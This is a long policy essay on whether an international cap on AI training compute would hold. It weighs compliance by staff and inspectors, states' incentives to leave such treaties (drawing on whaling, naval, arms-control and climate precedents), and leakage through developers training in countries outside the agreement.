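The signatories are also a minority. They make up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

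The letter does not mention training compute either. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Its options for American law include a temporary pause and a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce, but no fixed ceiling on the compute used to train each model. An earlier survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, found that 93% favoured laboratories pausing if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. These experts supported pausing in response to evidence of danger, whereas a precautionary cap would stop developers before they had such evidence.

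Some people outside the companies support something much stricter. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world.

People can also support a limit and still break it because they fear falling behind their rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in this position. Staff who think this way would need to trust the inspections as well as the level of the cap. Kahan has argued that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheats can increase cheating by making people think everyone does it. News of secret training runs might have the same effect on developers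 that had been obeying the cap.

### The people a compute cap would depend on

Nobody has studied how people behave under a compute cap, so applying these findings to one is inference. Among engineers, the spread of opinion probably matters more than the average. A company that wanted to exceed the cap could staff the project with people who thought the cap absurd, and the rest would only need to stay silent. Opinion also seems to differ between companies, based on the signature rates. Compliance with a disputed cap might therefore be highest at the developers whose staff worry most about AI.

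Company lawyers would decide how to read the unclear parts of the rules. The MIRI draft, for example, sets a lower ceiling for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, so someone has to decide which kind of training a project involves. In a doubtful case, a lawyer who thinks the cap is reasonable may advise caution, while one who thinks it is silly may look for the most generous reading. Most should go no further than that, because lawyers risk their licences by helping a client break the law.

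Kahan's argument applies most directly to inspectors. Suppose an inspector finds a run that reached 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, and reporting it would close the company. The inspector, who may use a larger model at work every day, would be tempted to attribute the excess to measurement error. But an inspectorate, unlike a court choosing jurors, can hire people who believe in its purpose, so reluctance to enforce the cap might do more damage among the prosecutors, judges and ministers who have to act on its reports.

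Whistleblowers risk their careers, and most would presumably do so only over something that alarmed them. Nearly a quarter of the people on the saved list had signed anonymously, even though two of the largest employers supported the letter. Under MIRI's cap, a secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal but would use only half the compute of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Few employees would give up a job to report it. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP might frighten even colleagues who thought the cap far too low. If so, the chance of a report would rise with the size of the violation, which would give violators some reason to keep their runs smaller.

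## Would a stricter cap lose member states?

Governments can force companies to obey a cap, but nobody can force a great power to join a treaty or stay in one. Each member has to believe it is better off inside the treaty than outside, and this is harder to believe when the treaty requires more. Strict limits have driven some states out of past agreements. But other strict treaties kept almost all their members, and states have also left agreements that required very little of them.

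### Demanding treaties and small memberships

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if every member prefers to stay without being forced to. Barrett (1994) used two models to study such agreements on shared environmental problems, and found in both that they achieve little when many countries are involved. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up the prediction as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", meaning that either many countries promise very little or a few promise a lot. The difficulty is that each country pays for its own efforts but shares the benefits with everyone, including countries that make no effort.

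*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) gives the usual test, under which a membership is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical countries, and every tonne of pollution that any of them cuts is worth $1 to each of the ten. Cutting q tonnes costs a country q²/2 dollars, so each extra tonne costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 1 tonne, because cutting more would cost it more than the $1 per tonne it gets back. An ambitious treaty counts the benefits to all its members, so each of its n members cuts n tonnes.

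With three members, each cuts 3 tonnes and the seven outsiders cut 1 each, making 16 in total. Each member nets $16 − $4.50 = $11.50. If one left, the other two would cut only 2 tonnes each and the total would fall to 12, so the leaver would net $12 − $0.50 = $11.50 and gain nothing by leaving. With four members, the total is 22 tonnes and each member nets $14, but a member that left would net $15.50. The ambitious treaty therefore can't keep more than three members.

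Suppose the treaty requires only 35% of the ambitious cut. If all ten countries join, each cuts 3.5 tonnes and nets $28.88. A country that left would net $28.85, three cents less, so all ten stay.

| Treaty | Members it can keep | Cut by each member (tonnes) | Total cut by all ten countries | Average net gain per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | $9.50 |
| Ambitious | 3 | 3 | 16 | $14.30 |
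| 50% of the ambitious cut | 6 | 3 | 22 | $19.10 |
| 35% of the ambitious cut | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | $28.88 |

If all ten could be held to the ambitious treaty, they would cut 100 tonnes and net $50 each, so even the best stable treaty falls well short of that. *Modesty may pay!*, a later article by Finus and Maus on the same idea, concludes that modest targets can explain why some real treaties have many members and succeed.

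This trade-off doesn't always hold. Karp and Simon (2012) showed that the small memberships in earlier work resulted from the particular formulas economists had chosen, and that under other conditions a large membership can be stable even when the gains from cooperation are large. They also found that making pollution cuts cheaper can increase membership.

Fewer countries matter for AI than for pollution. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that a few countries may be able to sustain large gains from cooperation where a great many can sustain only small ones. Its example of success is a four-country treaty on fur seals. A climate treaty with two or three members would be hopeless, but the United States and China have most of the frontier AI developers between them. Scher and colleagues think that if those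 two stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A deep agreement with very few members would therefore gain some time. After that, a single country outside the agreement could undo it, whereas a polluter outside a climate treaty cancels only part of what the members achieve.

### What a good compliance record means

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, took this as evidence that treaties need little enforcement, and blamed most violations on vague wording or on governments that lacked the means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. A good compliance record should therefore not be taken at face value without checking how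 demanding the treaties were.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many famous agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it.

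In one model, two trading countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If either cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% reduction. Deeper reductions need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't support a reduction of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but deeper reductions are harder to support because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

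By this measure, a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would be fairly shallow today, since it would stop few developers from doing what they already do. MIRI's ban at 10^24 would be extremely deep, so states' good record of complying with shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with it. There are a few encouraging exceptions, such as the INF and START treaties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that these made large cuts in nuclear arsenals with little formal enforcement, but doubt how much this proves, because the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time.

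### When a state would stay

A government deciding whether to stay under a compute cap has to weigh the risk that its compliance removes against what compliance costs. Roughly, it stays if

risk removed × loss from a catastrophe > forgone gains + (chance of being overtaken × harm from being overtaken).

These are all the government's own beliefs, and the risk removed includes the effect that its leaving would have on everyone else. Penalties for leaving would be a further reason to stay.

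Suppose a government thinks that leaving would wreck the agreement and raise the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade by 5 percentage points. It values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, so staying is worth $5 trillion. If it stays, it expects to forgo $2 trillion in economic gains. It also sees a 20% chance that a rival will overtake it, which would cost $10 trillion, so this risk adds an expected $2 trillion. The total expected cost of staying is $4 trillion, which is less than the $5 trillion benefit, so the government stays.

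If the parties then cut the cap to a tenth of its level and the forgone gains double, the cost rises to $6 trillion. The government will stay only if it thinks its compliance removes more than 6 percentage points of risk. A government that accepts the case for the lower cap may well think so. One that believes the danger level is far above both caps will see itself as paying more for the same safety, and will leave. So two states can face the same cost from a stricter cap, and only the one that thinks it too strict will leave.

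A lower cap can also increase the fear of being overtaken, because it takes less hardware to get well ahead of everyone who obeys. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a cheater with ten thousand H100s could train a model at ten times the limit in a month. Under a ban at 10^27, doing the same would take ten million H100s, about half of the world's frontier AI chips.

A country without large AI developers gives up little by complying with a stricter cap, but its compliance also reduces risk only slightly. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all such countries to follow the United States and China, attracted by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or pushed by sanctions.

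### The law of exit

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty, and Finke (2026) applies them to a compute cap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a party can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

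Under Article 62, a party can cite changed circumstances as grounds for leaving only if nobody foresaw the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. A government that came to think the cap too strict would struggle to meet this test. New evidence about the danger of AI would hardly be unforeseen, since uncertainty about the danger was a reason for the cap. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to abandon a treaty on building dams on the Danube. The court held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Finke suggests that a party could more plausibly use the article if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have.

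Arms treaties usually have a clause that avoids these difficulties. A party may leave after giving notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. It has to explain its decision but doesn't have to prove that the events justify it. Other states may still dispute the exit, and many do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

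| Agreement | Notice | Must the state cite extraordinary events? | Parties that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Whaling convention (1946) | About 6 months | No | Several, including Iceland (later returned) and Japan |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Yes | None |
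| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | No | United States, twice |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Yes | – |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Yes | – |

Finke chose a notice period of four months by imagining a non-party that was far behind but has just obtained enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at that point could be free of the cap before the newcomer got ahead. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but also points out that states are more likely to violate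 an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Without an exit clause, some states that would have withdrawn openly might secretly violate the agreement instead.

To protect the states that stay, the MIRI draft requires a departing state, during its twelve-month notice period, to give up or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. After it has left, the remaining parties may still sabotage, seize or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than the exit provisions they could readily find in past treaties.

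On paper, a state that left to train larger models would end up with less computing power than it had as a party. That threat might well keep a small country in. But the United States or China could refuse to hand over its chips, and the other could not take them without risking a war. The draft's commentary mentions stronger devices, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips. These might work even against a great power, but they would also give a government with doubts about the cap a strong reason not to join.

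A dissatisfied party is also unlikely to get the cap raised from inside. The Executive Council effectively decides whether to raise it, and does so by consensus. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either can block a higher cap.

The lower the cap, the further a party can exceed it once its notice period ends. A state with a million H100s could prepare for four months and then train a model with 10^27 FLOP in one month, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

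### Whaling

The whaling moratorium is the clearest case of a strict limit driving states out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and planned to reconsider by 1990. Changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, which supporters of whaling have never had, and the ban is still in force.

A member of the International Whaling Commission can exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and resumed the practice in 1993 without leaving. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. Iceland didn't object. It left in 1992, complaining that the commission had stopped managing whaling and was trying to abolish it. It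 returned in 2002 with a reservation to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019, after members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again.

The whaling countries still wanted to whale, but the commission, which many non-whaling countries had joined, no longer wanted to let them. In the early 1990s the commission's scientists developed a cautious method for setting sustainable catches. The members accepted it but never used it to replace the ban. The whaling countries could then argue that the original scientific reason for the ban had gone. A government might argue the same about a compute cap if researchers solved the safety problems behind it and the parties refused to raise it.

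The exits from the International Whaling Commission did surprisingly little damage. Japan had been taking 333 minke whales a season in the Antarctic for research. When it left the commission, it stopped hunting there and set its first commercial quota, for the second half of 2019, at 227 whales in its own waters. The world's whalers still catch far fewer whales than they did before the ban on commercial whaling. One reason is that few Japanese people eat whale any more, so Japan gave up little by hunting less. Leaving a compute cap would be much more tempting, because the gains that members forgo by staying would be large and probably growing.

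### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers thought Japan's share was too low from the start. Japan's governments accepted it anyway, and in 1930 signed a second treaty that extended limits to smaller warships. Over the next few years Japan invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and gave opponents of the treaties control of the navy. In December 1934, after failing to get equal limits, it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal.

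The 1930 treaty had tightened the limits, but the change in Japan's government and its aims probably mattered more. Japan objected mainly to the ratio, and would have resented being held to 60% of the American fleet at almost any total size. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees a similar conflict in a slowdown deal. Terms that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment, and terms that let China catch up might be unacceptable in Washington. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would not resolve this conflict.

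The parties also cheated while they were still members. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. They cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Even when American officials knew of or suspected violations, domestic politics discouraged a response.

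Leaving the naval treaty turned out badly for Japan. All the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to be about 30% the size of the American one by 1944. That was half the ratio set by the treaty, which Japan had left because it wanted a higher one.

### The ABM and INF treaties

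The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. From 1974, each could have one site with at most 100 interceptors. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, and left six months later. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". He also cited the end of the Soviet Union.

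The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly because the treaty was strict and partly because American interests had changed. It wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty prohibited at any size, so a somewhat higher limit on interceptors would not have kept it in. It has since deployed 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half of what the treaty allowed. Russia responded to the exit by abandoning START II, a nuclear treaty that had never taken effect, and later built weapons designed to get past missile defences. But the two countries had signed a new treaty reducing their nuclear forces a few weeks before the exit took effect.

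The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was stricter still. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. The ban largely held for about twenty years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. As Scher and colleagues note, Russia announced in 2025 that it too would stop observing the limits.

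The INF Treaty's limit was zero from the beginning, so it never became stricter. But China, a non-party, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range, and Russian leaders had complained for years that neighbouring countries had such missiles and Russia could not. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be a non-party training models that the parties had given up. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned, which suggests how far a state can prepare before its notice period ends.

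All these agreements lost a member, so they can't show how often strict treaties lose one. The Biological Weapons Convention is a complete ban, and none of its 189 parties has left. But Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted to past violations, and a state that can cheat undetected has no need to withdraw. The Paris Agreement is about as lenient as a treaty can be, since each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, yet the United States has left it twice. Exits seem to depend less on how low the limit is than on how much the state wants what it gave up, and few armies had much use for germ weapons.

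### Would determined states defect at any level?

Some critics think the level of a cap hardly matters, because rival powers would cheat on any agreement that constrained them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that states will undermine any framework that "actually restricts" their ability to advance their interests. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while China's rulers ignore it, and they put the chance that a treaty would really limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They would rather the United States kept chips and chip-making tools from its rivals.

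Dodge and Hochberg don't discuss particular caps, but by their reasoning a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fare no better than one of 10^24 as long as both were binding. A similar argument from game theory is that if each of two rivals would gain an advantage by secretly training a slightly better model than the agreement allows, each is tempted to cheat wherever they set the limit. If so, greater fear of AI would lower the cap without improving compliance.

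Some temptation to cheat always exists, but its size matters too. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, both sides are tempted at every level, yet they keep the shallow agreements because they would lose more from retaliation than they would gain by cheating. Even Versailles supports this to some extent. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew of the German violations and lacked the will to punish them, so it is at least partly a case of missing enforcement. The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with their view, because the Soviet Union gave up more than 1,800 missiles under it.

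Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think a strict agreement could hold because the parties would be afraid of what it prevents. If a government believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own citizens, it gains nothing by winning the race. The incentives to cheat are then "illusory", and inspections serve mainly to reassure each side that the other understands this. On this view, the risk removed would outweigh almost any gains a state gave up by staying in the agreement.

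Nuclear weapons offer some support. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and within a few years governments had accepted international inspections of a kind they had never allowed before. Only one of about 190 parties has left the NPT, but most of those countries had no serious plans to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want one, never joined, and North Korea left.

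Governments' fear of a catastrophe would also have to last. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and their proposed agreement might need to last for decades. Over that time governments would change, the forgone gains would grow and, if the cap worked, there would be no catastrophe to show why it was needed. A strict cap could therefore hold well among governments that had signed it out of fear, but lose members as less worried leaders replaced them. This can happen quickly, as when the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in 2025.

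### The odds of a breakdown

The AI Futures Project estimates that Plan A's deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. This is the best-known estimate of how long a slowdown deal would last, and Friedman quotes it as roughly 48%. It is a judgement by a few forecasters, since no comparable deal has ever existed.

If the risk were the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. This may be too pessimistic about the later years, because a deal that survived its first decade might become safer as governments got used to it. But the estimate is for a ceiling that rises and lets both countries keep improving their AI. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to give up more each year, so the deal would probably be less likely to last unless its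 members were much more frightened.

Friedman argues that better inspections would not solve this problem. Governments can use inspections to learn whether a rival has broken the rules, but they also need a reason to keep accepting those rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Such an agreement would be more likely to keep its members, partly because it would require much less of them than any of the proposed caps.

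## Could developers move to countries outside the agreement?

Developers could move to any state that stays out of the agreement or leaves it. How many could train models there above the cap depends mainly on access to chips. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea were all parties, a developer that moved could get advanced chips only from stocks already in non-party countries. But the lower the cap, the fewer chips a developer would need to exceed it.

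### What a developer would need abroad

A developer needs chips, electricity, staff, money and usually customers. The model itself is easy to move, since it is a file.

A small run needs little electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the thousand chips that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month need about 1.4 megawatts. In the Malaysian state of Johor alone, the contracted capacity of data centres rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report on the growing risks of using computing power in Southeast Asia. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a month would take about 1,400 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

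Money would also be a bigger obstacle for large training runs than for small ones. Renting one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million in rent and a run of 10^27 about $2 billion. The parties could forbid their banks and investors to fund such training anywhere in the world, which would be a serious problem for someone trying to raise $2 billion but probably not for someone who needs $2 million.

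Control over access to their markets gives the parties more leverage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the 10^24 ceiling, would ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries. A company that moved abroad to train a better model could not sell it in the United States or China, which would ruin most business plans. The ban would not stop a developer that worked for a government or released its model for anyone to download.

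### Where the chips are

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier count of large clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave 75% and 15%. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the 18% in other countries comes to about 3.6 million. Some of those countries would join the agreement, so a developer trying to escape it could use only part of that compute.

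Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies hold 71% of the world's total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. Some of the American companies' chips are abroad, and the US government could order the companies to turn away customers there.

New chips come from an even smaller group. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two Korean companies and an American one dominate production of the specialised memory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all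 joined, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips those countries already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

The risk depends heavily on which country is outside the agreement. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines but not the chips, so it could not supply a developer by itself. South Korea could do more, because Samsung makes both memory and advanced processors, though it would still depend on Dutch machines. If China stayed out, relocation would be a minor part of the problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But 10% of the world's stock is about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough each month for two training runs of 10^27 FLOP or two thousand of 10^24 FLOP.

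### Chinese companies that train abroad

The best evidence on relocation comes from American chip controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries, and many did. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, and offshore training rose steadily after Washington restricted another chip in April 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Wallstreetcn reported that data-centre staff called it a common compromise to train models abroad and run them in China. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

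Estimates of how much compute Chinese users access remotely vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. That would be over a third of the 2.8 million total available to them, and more than the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, thinks the figure is probably near 670,000 but cannot rule out one as high as 9 million.

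ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because long-distance connections cause delays. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that Alibaba and ByteDance did so. The argument also seems wrong in principle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, not with the engineers.

These figures show that a developer can move its training without moving its headquarters or most of its staff. A cap that applied only to training on a party's own territory would still allow this. None of the figures is a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many chips the companies would have used at home without the controls. They also don't show how many companies would have broken a ban, because the controls left renting legal.

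The individual rentals also show how much the level of a cap matters. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 in Japan. INF Tech's chips would be plenty for breaking a low cap even if, according to an objection Tan mentions, they were far too few to train a new frontier model.

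Two American rules provide further comparisons. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries to 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, but the US government never enforced it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in export-law units, which convert to about 760 H100s. The table assumes that a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s and that every chip works on the same run.

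| Chips in one country or data centre | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 760 | 39 days | 13 months | 108 years |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | 5,750 | 5 days | 7 weeks | 14 years |
| Tencent's rental in Japan | 37,500 | 19 hours | 8 days | 2.2 years |
| Country limit in the Diffusion Rule | 49,901 | 14 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |

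A country could therefore have obeyed the Diffusion Rule, which was strict enough to anger American allies, and still hosted a month-long training run that used fifty times the compute allowed under MIRI's ceiling. To keep developers from escaping a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the parties would have to track clusters that are not large by current industry standards, whereas under a cap of 10^27 FLOP they would need to track few clusters beyond the largest sites.

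### What happened when Washington closed the gap

The November rule applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the chips are. Existing data centres that serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

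By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Chinese companies had anticipated this and were hurrying to rent capacity a week earlier, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported. Negotiators of a compute cap should expect a similar rush in the months between signing and enforcement.

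Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, although American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers had already put it behind schedule. The companies made these forecasts within days of the rule, and they have an interest in how people see it. Still, the forecasts suggest that whoever controls the chips can make relocation much less useful, even without the host country's help.

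Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States, which was also legal. Tan thought strict customer checks might push data centres in third countries towards Chinese chips. That alternative would disappear if China joined the compute cap and controlled its own chip exports.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to earn new coins. China was the largest mining country when its government began shutting mines down in May and June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations. It estimates that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22% in September. Between April 2021 and January 2022, the American share rose from 17% to 38%,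 and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 13%.

China's share of mining probably never fell to zero. The Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had kept working behind foreign internet addresses and then become less careful about hiding their location. Mining in China also seems to have lasted. In November 2025, four years after the ban, Reuters reported that one industry tracker put China's share at 14% and another firm at 15 to 20%.

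Worldwide mining power fell by about half by July 2021 but had fully recovered by the end of the year. Leakage, measured by total computation, was therefore close to 100% within months, although some of the recovery came from new machines rather than machines moved out of China.

Bitcoin mining is close to the worst case for a ban. The system issues new coins at a fixed rate, so when Chinese miners switched off, every remaining machine earned more, which gave miners elsewhere a reason to take their place. Chinese companies also made most of the mining machines and were free to sell them abroad. A mine needs only cheap power and a few technicians, though power shortages led Kazakhstan to cut off its miners in early 2022 to protect its grid. AI training requires scarcer chips and people. But a thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which are not much harder to ship than mining machines.

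### How much leakage would defeat a cap?

A carbon tax in one country can push factories into another, and climate policy has the longest record of estimates of this leakage. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 economic modelling studies in 2014 and found an average predicted leakage of 14%, with most estimates between 5 and 25%. The average fell to 6% where countries also charged for the carbon in imports, a policy that resembles MIRI's ban on foreign AI services. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan looked for actual leakage from manufacturing under the European Union's carbon market and found no evidence of it. But regulators had given exposed industries many free permits, and a steelworks is much harder to move than a training run.

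Leakage of 20% would not by itself make a cap useless. Suppose it stops 100 large runs a year and 20 of them reappear abroad. If those 20 are as risky as the ones they replace, the risk from this group of runs falls by 80%. If each is three times as risky, the remaining risk is 20 × 3 = 60, compared with 100 before. The total rises only if a run abroad is more than five times as risky. In general, the break-even point is

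1 / leakage rate.

| Leakage rate | Comparable case | A cap raises total risk if a run abroad is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Climate models with a charge on imports | 17 times as risky |
| 14% | Climate models without one | 7 times as risky |
| 20% | The example above | 5 times as risky |
| 50% | None | 2 times as risky |
| 100% | Roughly, bitcoin mining after 2021 | As risky as at home, or slightly more |

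Training abroad could well be riskier, since the developers most willing to move may be the least careful, but a factor of five is large. A run abroad could also be bigger than the one it replaced, which would count towards the same factor.

Adding up risks like this works when each run has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of 100 independent runs had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.4%. Cutting the number to 20 would still leave a 64% chance. The break-even point barely changes, at about 4.5 times the original risk per run, but the cap's benefit is much smaller, because removing 80% of the runs reduces the chance of a catastrophe by only about a third. So people who think large training runs are extremely dangerous have the most reason to worry about leakage, even at modest rates.

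### Do companies leave when they threaten to?

AI companies have threatened to leave over much milder rules and mostly stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He backed down within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in several European cities and signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Meta refused to sign and has withheld some models from Europe, but still does business there. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California AI safety law could drive engineers and companies out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California passed a narrower law in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed.

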